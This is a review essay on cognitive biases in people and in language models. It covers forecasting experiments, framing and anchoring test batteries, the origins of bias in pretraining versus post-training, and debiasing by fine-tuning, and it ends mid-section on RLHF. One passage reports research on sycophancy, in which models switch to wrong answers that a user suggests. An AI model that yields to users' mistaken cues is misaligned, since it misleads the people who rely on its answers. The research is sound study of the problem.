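Knowing the right answer can make it harder to predict people who don't. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, had 51 business students predict the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from reports written at the start of that year. They then told other students the actual earnings and paid them for accurately guessing the first group's average prediction. Ideally, these informed students would have ignored the actual earnings. Camerer and colleagues measured how far they failed to do so:

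w = (guess − first group's prediction) ÷ (actual earnings − first group's prediction)

For example, w would be 0.3 if the first group predicted $3.00 a share, the company earned $4.00, and an informed student guessed $3.30. A student who fully ignored the actual earnings would score 0, and one who assumed everyone knew them would score 1.

Informed students' guesses were biased towards the actual earnings. Of those who guessed individually, 13 learned the correct answer after each guess and 19 did not, but the feedback made no detectable difference. In a separate experiment, informed students traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, and trading cut the bias by about half. The less biased traders were somewhat more active, which may have moved prices in the right direction.

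Camerer and colleagues also had 31 students guess the first group's predictions without knowing the actual earnings. Their guesses were scattered around the first group's actual predictions, with no consistent error. Being in the same position as the people they were predicting clearly helped. But the two groups shared ignorance of the earnings, not a bias, so the result applies to debiasing mainly where losing a bias means learning the right answer.

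### Seeing bias in other people

People can attribute a bias to others without noticing it in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) described eight biases to 24 Stanford students and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each one. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Another class also rated themselves lower than their classmates, though by less (5.05 against 5.85), so the first result may not simply reflect a belief that Stanford students are more rational than most people.

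In a second study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on a set of personal qualities. Pronin and colleagues then told the students that 70–80% of people do this, and asked how they would score on objective measures. Only 24% of the 79 acknowledged that they had rated themselves too favourably.

In a third study, Pronin and colleagues gave pairs of students a fake test of social intelligence. One student in each pair received a high score and the other a low score, regardless of their answers. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score considered the test more valid. When asked how much their scores had influenced their opinions of the test, these students rated their partner's bias at 4.30 out of 7 and their own at 3.57.

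The students didn't need to recognise a bias in themselves to expect it in others. However, the researchers had described each bias to them, giving them the kind of information people use according to the theory account. The surveys also compared one set of ratings with another, not with behaviour, so they cannot show whether the students judged other people accurately or too cynically.

### Forecasting experiments

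Predictions of real experiments provide a better test of accuracy. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academics and non-experts to forecast how hard people would work under various incentives. Nearly 10,000 online workers had spent ten minutes alternately pressing two keys, scoring a point for each pair of presses. The task had 18 versions, some offering different amounts of money and others using motives such as comparison with other workers or giving to charity. The forecasters saw the average scores for three versions and predicted the other 15.

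The average forecast of 208 academics, including behavioural economists and psychologists, correlated with the results at 0.77. It missed the actual scores by 94 points on average, or about 5%. The typical academic was off by 169 points, and 96% of the academics did worse than the average forecast. Academics who had published on the motive in question were no more accurate than those who hadn't, and neither were those who had used the same online platform for research.

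Non-experts predicted the scores less accurately than the academics did, but ranked the versions of the task about as well. The rank correlation between forecasts and results was about 0.4 for a typical individual in either group. For the average forecast, it was 0.83 among the academics and 0.95 among forecasters from the same online platform as the workers. DellaVigna and Pope explain that many non-experts expected too little effort in all versions of the task, which made their predictions of scores less accurate but did not hurt their rankings.

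The academics could predict the behaviour of people in quite different circumstances from their own, so knowledge may partly make up for that difference. But the best ranking came from forecasters much like the workers, and these forecasters may have imagined doing the task themselves. DellaVigna and Pope did not measure whether the forecasters would have responded to the same incentives, so the academics may have shared the motives they were predicting.

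Being prone to a bias is not enough for people to predict its full strength. The students without mugs would presumably have overvalued one if they had owned it, yet they underestimated how much owners would want for theirs. These experiments do not show whether being prone to a bias is necessary to predict it, because none of them compared people who were prone to a bias with people who were immune. They are also weak evidence about language models, because a model has read far more records of human choices than any person has, and might predict a bias from those records even where people would have to rely on their own reactions.

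## Tests of framing, anchoring and related biases in language models

People usually see only one version of a bias question, because seeing both could reveal what is being tested. A language model can answer each version in a separate conversation, with no memory of the other, so researchers can measure how much a cue changes a single model's answers. They have collected millions of such answers.

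### How a bias test works

A typical test uses two prompts that differ only in the cue. Kahneman and Tversky wrote the framing item below for people in 1979, and *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on it.

| | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting gift, on top of whatever you own | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Sure option | Win $500 | Lose $500 |
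| Gamble | 50% chance of winning $1,000, otherwise nothing | 50% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing |

In both versions, the sure option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version. Bini and colleagues call this pattern human-like and taking the sure option both times rational. They classify gambling both times as neither human-like nor rational, although it is as consistent as taking the sure option both times.

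*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) includes an anchoring item in which the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company, allocating a budget to promote a new service package on social media. In the control version, the model answers the question "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" by picking an option from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The other version adds a question before this one: "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?"

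Malberg and colleagues usually score a bias by dividing the difference between a model's two answers by the larger answer, with a positive sign for a shift in the human direction. If a model allocates 40% without the anchor and 60% with it, the score is 20 ÷ 60 = 0.33. Dividing by the length of the scale would give 0.20, and dividing by the distance from the first answer to the anchor of 87% would give 20 ÷ 47 = 0.43. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Dividing by the larger answer also magnifies shifts between small numbers, so a move from 10% to 20% scores 0.50 but a move from 80% to 90% scores 0.11.

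A manager might reasonably take the 87% as a hint about what the company expects. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, separates hints from noise by presenting the same number in two ways, as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. The high anchor is 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor is the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang then computes an anchoring index on a logarithmic scale:

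index = ln(estimate after high anchor ÷ estimate after low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

For a true value of 900, the anchors would be 1,350 and 600. A model that answered 950 and 850 would have an index of about 14%. A model that uses information sensibly should have a higher index for the reliable source than for the random numbers, unless it already knows the answer.

### The large batteries

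*Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (Echterhoff, Liu et al., 2024) introduced BiasBuster, a set of 13,465 prompts about university admissions. To test framing, the researchers showed a model a student's profile and asked either whether it would admit the student or whether it would reject them. GPT-4 admitted 37.5% of students when asked about admitting them and 78% when asked about rejecting them.

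Much of that 40.5-point gap could come from a general reluctance to say yes rather than from framing. GPT-4 answered "yes" to only 37.5% of the questions about admitting and 22% of those about rejecting. The smaller of two Llama 2 models had almost no gap, but only because it rejected nearly everyone.

Malberg and colleagues ran a much broader set of tests, covering 30 biases that management publications often discuss. They had GPT-4o write 200 scenarios in which a manager makes a decision, then gave 20 models five tests for each combination of bias and scenario, or 30,000 tests in all. Every bias appeared in at least some of the models. The average score was 0.41 for framing and 0.39 for anchoring, although individual models' anchoring scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.67. On average, the models showed two biases strongly in the opposite direction from people, favouring change where people tend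 to stick with what they have.

Malberg and colleagues also scored a program that picked options at random. Its average bias score was about 0 because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. When they ignored direction, its average was 0.54, higher than that of any language model they tested. A large shift on a single test is therefore weak evidence of bias. A low average can also be misleading. The smallest Llama model seemed fairly unbiased, but it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests.

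For *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper and colleagues worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates covering eight biases. They filled in each template 25 times, wrote each filled-in version at five levels of detail, and collected over 2.8 million answers from 45 models. The average rate of biased answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%. Larger models tended to give fewer biased answers. More detailed prompts also tended to reduce bias, but they made models more likely to attribute people's behaviour to their character. Models from the same family could differ widely. For example, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini gave biased answers to about 74% of the framing prompts, compared with 18% for its larger successor, Phi-4.

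These percentages count biased answers to single questions, not shifts between two versions of a question. In one example, the model is told that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year and then has to say how many people live in the state. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as anchored, but a model that hadn't learned Florida's population might have given the same answer without the anchor. In another example, the model chooses between 100 coins for certain and a gamble worth 150 on average. Taking the certain coins counts as biased, though a cautious but consistent person might also take them.

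### Do biases fade as models improve?

In 2023, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported that human-like errors had emerged as language models grew but had largely disappeared in ChatGPT. They tested the models on problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 pence, but it costs 5.

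Later evidence supports the finding for problems like these. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a 2026 model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev answered nine such problems correctly in all 4,500 attempts, including three that the researchers had adapted.

The improvement did not extend to every bias. Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general capability and its overall bias. On anchoring, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.35, while the newer and more capable GPT-4o scored 0.60.

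Bini and colleagues offer a partial explanation by separating questions of belief from questions of preference. Belief questions, one of which tests anchoring, ask what is true or likely. Preference questions, such as the one about the $1,000 gift, ask what the model would choose. They put ten belief questions and six preference questions to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, repeating each question 100 times.

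Larger and newer models gave more rational answers about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly rational on all ten belief questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. Larger and newer models gave less rational, more human-like answers about preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. Across all the model families, however, the increase in human-like preferences with size was not statistically significant.

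The models' beliefs were also less rational on a harder task. Bini and colleagues showed models a chart of a random series and asked for forecasts. People tend to expect such a series to stay near its latest value for longer than it does. The large models avoided this error when forecasting the next value, but made it when forecasting five steps ahead.

Memorisation could explain some of the contrast between the belief and preference questions. The 16 questions come from published psychology research, so a larger model may have memorised the correct answers to the belief questions and people's usual answers to the preference questions. Bini and colleagues also put both versions of some questions in one prompt, which could let a model recognise the experiment.

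Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) take a more pessimistic view in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, arguing that most biases have persisted in later models and have often worsened. The studies they cite for this trend mostly concern social biases, such as racial and gender bias, so they provide little evidence about framing or anchoring.

### Which biases persist in newer models

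Anchoring has persisted in many models. The evidence Jhang reviews is mixed. Some researchers found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, but Lou and Sun found that it persisted in stronger GPT models. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, reran 30 of Malberg and colleagues' items on seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model's answers shifted towards the anchors, by an average of 16% of the scale, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the shift. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only five items for each bias.

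Frames moved the same models' answers by 34% of the scale on average, but Kraishan reports that they moved in the opposite direction from people's. This reversal needs checking because Kraishan subtracts the answer without the cue from the answer with it, the opposite order from Malberg and colleagues' usual formula, but describes using the original setting for direction. For any item that Malberg and colleagues scored with their usual formula, this mismatch would make a human-like shift look reversed without changing its size.

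Other tests found framing effects in the same direction as in people. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 on the disease problem and three similar scenarios. Every model chose the safe option less often when the prompt described losses. The gap was 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 62 for GPT-4.1 and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. When the models could first read four cards with more information about the options, GPT-4.1's gap fell to 4 points, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. The cards mostly favoured the safe option, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean that a model was less susceptible to framing.

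Chandramouli and Gernand also describe a test of 20 models by Ge and colleagues (2026), in which framing affected conversational models but not reasoning models. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) studies framing in high-stakes advice rather than gambles. By Chandramouli and Gernand's account, switching between gain and loss wordings of the same probability changed the type of recommendation in about a third of the matched sets of prompts. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and direct reversals were less common.

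A test that records only Jev's choices would miss the effects of framing and past spending on the probabilities it gives to the options. In the disease problem, Jev chose the certain programme 100% of the time when the prompt described lives saved and 97% of the time when it described deaths, a gap of 3 points compared with 50 among Tversky and Kahneman's students. But the change of frame raised the probability Jev gave the gamble by 34 points. Jev also rejected a bad investment in all 2,000 tests of the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue a project because of what one has already spent. But mentioning past spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the original version of the item.

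Imperatrice and colleagues also adapted the experiment in which German judges rolled loaded dice. Jev's average sentence for the shoplifter was 6.25 months after a roll of 3 and 6.55 months after a roll of 9. The effect was small but statistically clear, with an anchoring index of 5%, compared with about 42% for the judges.

There is less evidence about the leading general-purpose models of 2026. Jhang's tests included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but mainly compared ways of asking for an estimate. Jhang concludes that a model with near-perfect arithmetic can still be biased by context.

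### Famous items and unfamiliar ones

Jev's results on another bias, the conjunction fallacy, show that a famous question can be a misleading test. People commit this fallacy when they judge that someone is more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than to have the job at all, which is impossible. Jev answered the original question correctly 500 times out of 500. When Imperatrice and colleagues edited the question, Jev answered incorrectly 500 times out of 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 conjunction tasks, it made the error in 54% of its answers.

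In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested for this problem systematically by comparing textbook items with invented ones of the same structure and by varying whether the prompt named the experiment. Most of the experiments used gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights.

| | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring index, familiar facts | 0% | 0% |
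| Anchoring index, invented quantities | 95% | 101% |
| Framing effect, textbook scenario | 2 points | 62 points |
| Framing effect, invented scenario | 2 points | 79 points |

This model would have appeared immune to anchoring if tested only on familiar facts, and almost completely anchored if tested only on invented quantities. Neither result would show whether it is biased, because it could recall the familiar facts without estimating, as with the redwoods, and the anchor was its only information about the invented quantities, as Bose acknowledges. Quantities about which the model has partial information would make a more informative test.

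The framing effect was larger in the invented scenario than in the textbook one, so the results cannot come from repeating a memorised percentage. The model may instead have learned the general pattern of results in framing experiments. But Bose used only one scenario of each type, so the difference could be peculiar to those two stories.

### Wording, human baselines and prediction

A model's answer may change with a biasing cue only because it changes with almost any rewording. Pagliaro (2026), cited by Bose, tested eleven biases in eight models and found that, for most biases, the choice of wording created more uncertainty than random variation between answers. Describing losses raised Jev's probability of choosing the gamble by 34 points in the original framing test but lowered it by 11 points in an edited version. A stable human-like bias should not reverse when the story changes. On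 another task, reversing the order of the options changed Jev's rate of correct choices by 34 points. Researchers need several paraphrases of each item, and a control that changes the wording without adding a biasing cue, before they can attribute a shift to framing or anchoring.

Even a reliable shift is hard to interpret without human answers to the same item. Malberg and colleagues did not test people on their scenarios, so the average anchoring score they found, 0.39, could be higher or lower than people's. Chandramouli and Gernand collected answers from 198 students. When students read at most one card before deciding, their decisions differed by 19 points between the gain and loss scenarios, a smaller gap than any model showed without cards. But the students always saw the gain scenarios first, and the loss scenarios were about different topics, so the frame may not explain the whole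 gap.

None of these batteries measures how well a model predicts people, so a score of zero fits either of the unbiased rows of the redwood table. Bose's framing test comes closest to distinguishing those two rows. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B almost always chose the sure option under either frame. When the prompt did name it, the model showed a framing effect of 62 points on the textbook scenario, compared with about 50 in people. This suggests that the model had learned how people respond to frames. But the prompt asked for the model's own choice, not a forecast, so the result doesn't show how accurately it would predict a new group of people.

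## Experiments on where the biases come from

If a model picks up a bias in pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, it learns the bias from the same text that teaches it how people behave, so removing the bias might damage that knowledge. If the bias comes from post-training, developers may be able to remove it more easily by changing that later stage, without affecting the base model's knowledge.

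Research on a simpler kind of bias gives this idea some support. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, and looked for answers that a model gave in more than 65% of attempts. They called a bias deep if the model usually kept its favourite when they put the question in everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and shallow if it didn't. In the Olmo-3-7B models, deep biases affected 9.8% of questions before post-training and 12.6% after it, while shallow biases rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Further training for variety cut deep biases by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. But deep biases were rarer to begin with, so the two reductions may be similar in proportion.

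### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether tuned models have more similar biases when they share a base model or when they share instruction data. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B as base models because instruction tuning had moved some of their biases in opposite directions. One was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. Positive scores indicate bias in the human direction, and on valid arguments tuning had lowered OLMo's score from 0.04 to −0.32 and raised T5's from −0.03 to 0.50.

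The researchers first measured how much biases vary by chance. They tuned each base model three times on its usual instruction dataset (Tulu-2 for OLMo, Flan for T5), changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the weights being trained. They then scored each model on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' tests.

Some scores varied widely with the seed. OLMo's status quo bias score was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 across the three seeds. Averaging over seeds made the scores more stable, but the averages correlated only moderately with the scores of the original tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). A difference between one base model and one tuned model can therefore be partly due to chance.

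In the second step, the researchers swapped the datasets, tuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. They treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and measured the distances between points. On average, models that shared a base were about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, while models that shared instruction data were only about 4% closer to each other than to the rest.

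The silhouette score, a standard measure of clustering, gave a similar result. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each point is much nearer to its own group than to the other. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups averaged 0.014. Only the grouping by base was statistically significant, but even 0.104 means the groups overlapped heavily. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on the Tulu-2 or ShareGPT dataset.

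The overall pattern need not hold for every bias. The average scores for framing, anchoring and the bandwagon effect (a form of social proof) were:

| | OLMo on Tulu-2 | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu-2 | T5 on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Bandwagon effect | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Framing seems to depend almost entirely on the base model. But the original tuned models scored 0.35 (OLMo) and 0.44 (T5) on framing, so the large gap in the table may come from the researchers' less compute-intensive tuning method, which trained a small set of added weights. Anchoring also depends on the base model, but less consistently, since T5 on Tulu-2 scored 0.28, 0.29 and −0.01 with the three seeds. The bandwagon effect shows no clear pattern.

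Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. Their experiment shows that the choice of base model matters, but it doesn't show that the pretraining text is responsible, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. The researchers could not afford to train new base models on different text.

### Evidence that post-training adds bias

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, had suggested the opposite. It compared base models with their tuned versions on three biases, including the certainty effect, which is people's extra preference for a sure thing. In one version of the question, the model chose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. In the other, it chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. Both chances are a quarter of what they were, which should not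 change a consistent person's choice. The bias score was the share of $3,000 choices in the first version minus the share in the second.

Mistral's score rose from 0.03 in the base model to 0.29 after instruction tuning. The original GPT-3 scored 0.00, and two later versions with more post-training scored 0.24 and 0.67. Most scores for belief bias also rose.

A base model may score low only because it is not doing the task. When the researchers tested whether adding an inferior product changed a model's choice between two others, the original GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever the products were. The researchers also scored base models by the probability of each answer, but tuned models by the text they wrote. When the base version of Mistral was shown the format with a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt, its certainty score rose from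 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. The other base models' scores stayed low.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a bias that is harder to trace to human text. They gave models and people moral dilemmas, including everyday ones adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The models favoured inaction more than people did. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip depending on whether the question asked about doing something or not doing it. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, this yes–no gap averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in four models.

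To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases, as Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. This comparison covers only one family of models, but post-training may well add the yes–no bias. People barely show this bias, so a developer could try to remove it without removing anything the model needs to predict them. GPT-4's reluctance to say yes in the university admissions test may be a similar case.

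### How both findings can hold

Of the two papers by Itzhak's group, *Instructed to Bias* examines how much a model changes during post-training, and *Planted in Pretraining* examines why tuned models differ from one another. Suppose that instruction tuning triples a base model's bias, whichever dataset developers use. One model's bias would go from 0.05 to 0.15 and another's from 0.15 to 0.45. Post-training would then account for the whole increase in each model, but the tuned models would differ from each other only because of their pretraining.

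Research on misleading hints suggests how this could happen inside a network. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with cues such as a user's remark that a wrong option is probably right. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the cue switched to the wrong option with it. For four of the five base models, the switch rate was at most 4% of the tuned version's rate, and they concluded that post-training largely shapes the tendency to follow misleading cues.

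A few months later, three of the same researchers qualified this conclusion in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026). They found that most base models can barely answer questions formatted as a chat, so they have few correct answers to switch away from. When the base and tuned versions were both given the questions as plain text, the base models switched often. Tuning reduced switching in four of six model families and may have increased it in one.

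They then looked for the parts of the network responsible. An attention head is a component that lets the network draw on information from earlier words. In three of the five models, the researchers reset eight heads to the state they had without the cue, and this undid 69% to 92% of the switches. The same heads accounted for most of the effect of four kinds of cue, including a user's suggestion and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option. Copying the base model's weights for such heads into a tuned model barely changed how often it switched, so tuning had not created the weakness in those heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also found most of the relevant heads in a base model, and reports that post-training strengthened the ones that carry the user's opinion.

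Very little training was enough to activate these heads in chats. Gupta and colleagues trained a base version of Llama 3.1 on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering requests, with no misleading cues. In chat format, the trained model switched at least as often as one trained on 939,000 examples. They also compared models from two families before and after the final stage of reinforcement learning. The cue had a stronger effect afterward in 12 of 13 tests.

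These cues resemble social proof more than framing or anchoring, and nearly all the tests were multiple-choice. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that every bias from pretraining is tied to the model's knowledge of people. Heads that pick out an answer suggested in the prompt may be a general tool for using context, which the model would need even if its training text contained no examples of people giving in to a suggestion. A bias's origin in pretraining therefore does not settle whether removing it would make the model worse at predicting people.

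### Copying a bias after reading about it

A more direct way to test for a connection is to tell a model how people behave and see whether its own choices change. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, did this with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that the two had equal value but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. They swapped the two currencies in other sessions.

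The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. Since the currencies are worth the same, the lottery always pays 10. When the sure amount was also 10, 37.5% of the simulated participants took it if it was in the popular currency but not if it was in the other. When the sure amount was 5, 17.0% still did so, even though following the crowd halved their payment.

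Following the crowd is not necessarily a mistake when it costs nothing, since people might have a good reason for liking Tenits. The second experiment therefore swapped the amounts, and the models were told that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who valued the currencies equally would choose the larger amount, so this choice doesn't reveal a preference for Tenits, only that people do not value a Tana at more than 12/11 of a Tenit. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o always inferred in its explanations that people liked Tenits better.

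In this second experiment, the models wrongly attributed a preference to people and also copied it. The prompt's wording may have encouraged the error, because it still included the statement that people treat the currencies differently. A reader could reasonably take the examples as illustrations of that difference.

The other experiments dealt with loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Researchers express it as a number, λ (lambda), which is 1 for someone who weighs them equally and 2 for someone who gives losses twice the weight. Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models about an invented study in which people either avoided or accepted coin tosses that could win them $6 or lose them various amounts, then offered the models the same bets. When the people in the study were loss-averse, Qwen's choices implied a λ of 1.74, compared with about 0.93 when they sought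 gains. GPT-4o's figures were about 1.24 and 1.07. Changing the invented study's size from 43 participants to 10,583 made almost no difference.

Finally, the models read the abstract of one of three real reviews of research on loss aversion. The reviews put λ in people at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. (Yechiam co-wrote the one with the lowest figure.) The higher the figure in the abstract, the more loss-averse the models' own choices were:

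| | After the abstract reporting 1.96 | After the abstract reporting 1.07 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own λ | 1.785 | 1.043 |
| Qwen's own λ | 1.170 | 1.047 |

With a λ of 1.785, a model would refuse an even chance of winning $6 or losing $4, although the bet is worth $1 on average. With a λ of 1.043, it would accept the bet with a loss of up to about $5.75. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 when it read no abstract, so most of the bias came from reading the abstract that reported strong loss aversion in people. Reading the full papers had a similar but smaller effect, with a λ of 1.519 after the first review and 1.082 after the last.

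This is direct evidence of entanglement, because information about other people's bias changed the models' own behavior, even when the text described it as a bias. We would expect this on the simulator account, since a passage about loss-averse people makes it more likely that the speaker is loss-averse.

The instructions might also explain the results with the abstracts. Models that read an abstract were told to answer using only the information provided, all of which was about how people treat losses. They might have taken this as a request to choose as those people would. Models that read no abstract did not get this instruction, so the comparison with them is less reliable. But the instruction was the same for all three abstracts, so it cannot explain the differences between them on its own. The experiments with currencies and coin tosses did not use it.

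The effect also depends on how the researchers present the choices. In a follow-up, GPT-4o decided on all the coin tosses together instead of one at a time. The reported human behaviour then changed GPT-4o's choices only when the possible gain and loss were equal, so that copying people did not lower its expected winnings.

Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers about biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies if language models copy the behaviour the papers describe. They tested only two models, both well behind the best models of 2026, and supplied the information in the prompt. A model that copies behaviour described in its prompt might not copy behaviour described in thousands of papers in its pretraining data, which also includes textbooks that explain why the behaviour is a mistake. The researchers also never asked the models to forecast what new groups of people would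 choose, so their experiments cannot show whether a model that did not copy the biases would predict people less accurately.

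## Removing biases by further training

The most direct way to test whether a debiased model can still predict people is to train a bias out of a model and then ask it what people would do. Researchers have done the first step in three main ways: training models on correct answers, giving less weight to human feedback that looks biased, and training models to give the same answer with and without a biasing cue. All three made models less susceptible to bias, at least on questions like those in the training data. But none of these studies also measured how well the models predicted people, so the only evidence on that is indirect.

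### Training on correct answers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, tried to remove extrapolation bias, the tendency to give recent values too much weight in a forecast. They adapted an experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues (2023), in which about 207 people forecast a series of numbers that followed a simple rule:

next value = ρ × current value + random noise

The persistence, ρ (rho), sets how much of the current value carries over into the next one. When ρ is 0, the series is pure noise around zero, so the best forecast is always 0. When ρ is 1, the best forecast is the current value.

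Gao and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, 40 past values and asked for the next two. They then revealed one more value and asked again, which gave them an earlier and a later forecast of the same number. From many such pairs they estimated b in the equation

actual value − later forecast = a + b × (later forecast − earlier forecast)

A negative b means the model overreacts to new values. At ρ = 0 the estimate was −0.456, so each extra 10 points of upward revision left the forecast about 4.6 points too high. Overreaction shrank steadily as persistence (ρ) rose, as it had in people, and the estimate was −0.260 at ρ = 1.

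Instructions did not remove the bias. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor left b at −0.472 when the persistence ρ was 0. A paragraph that explained the bias and asked the model to avoid it helped more at ρ = 1, where b was −0.150, than at ρ = 0, where b was −0.438.

Gao and colleagues then trained the model on about 30,000 rounds of the task. The target answer was the best forecast given the rule, not the value that happened to come next. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A layer of the network normally multiplies its input x by a large table of weights, W. With LoRA, it computes

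output = Wx + BAx

where A and B are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers, but an A with 8 rows and a B with 8 columns hold only 80,000 between them. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training begins to adjust A and B. The whole procedure cost a few hundred dollars.

On new series, b was −0.073 at ρ = 0 and −0.027 at ρ = 1, and did not differ significantly from zero at any level of persistence. The forecasts of the next value clearly improved. At ρ = 0, where they should all have been 0, their standard deviation fell from 18.9 to 4.0. The forecasts two steps ahead improved less, and at ρ = 0, where they should also have been 0, half of them were above 10. Some forecasts were therefore still not rational, even though b was near zero.

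The same method had mixed results on the stock market. Gao and colleagues gave the model 12 months of returns for companies in the S&P 500, without names or dates, and asked it to forecast the next month's return. Before training, an extra 10 percentage points in the latest month raised the forecast by 3.9 points (a coefficient of 0.394). In the test period, 2016 to 2024, the actual next-month return tended to be about 0.5 points lower after such an increase. After training on real returns from 2001 to 2011, the same increase lowered the model's forecast by 1.2 points (a coefficient of −0.120). This was more than twice the actual reversal, although the estimate of that reversal is imprecise.

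Training removed one bias, and the model's forecasts became weakly but positively related to actual returns, which they had not been before. But training also made the forecasts too optimistic. The average forecast rose from 1.1% a month, the same as the average return, to 2.9%.

Gao and colleagues argue that LoRA preserves a model's general abilities because the original weights W stay frozen, but they report no test of those abilities. Freezing W doesn't guarantee that the abilities survive, because the added term BAx affects the model's output on every prompt, including questions about how other people forecast.

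They did not test human prediction either, although Afrouzi's participants would have been a natural group to predict. Before training, the model's own forecasts were a rough substitute for the participants' forecasts, as in the top row of the redwood table, but after training they no longer were. Asking the trained model what the participants would have forecast would show whether it could predict their overreaction without overreacting itself.

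### Discounting biased feedback

Often there is no correct answer to train on, so developers rely on people to choose the better of two responses. Any bias in those choices can pass to the model. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by giving less weight to choices that look biased.

In this kind of training, developers first fit a reward model, which assigns each response a score r that should account for people's choices. The usual assumption is

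P(a person prefers response 1 to response 2) = logistic(β × (r₁ − r₂))

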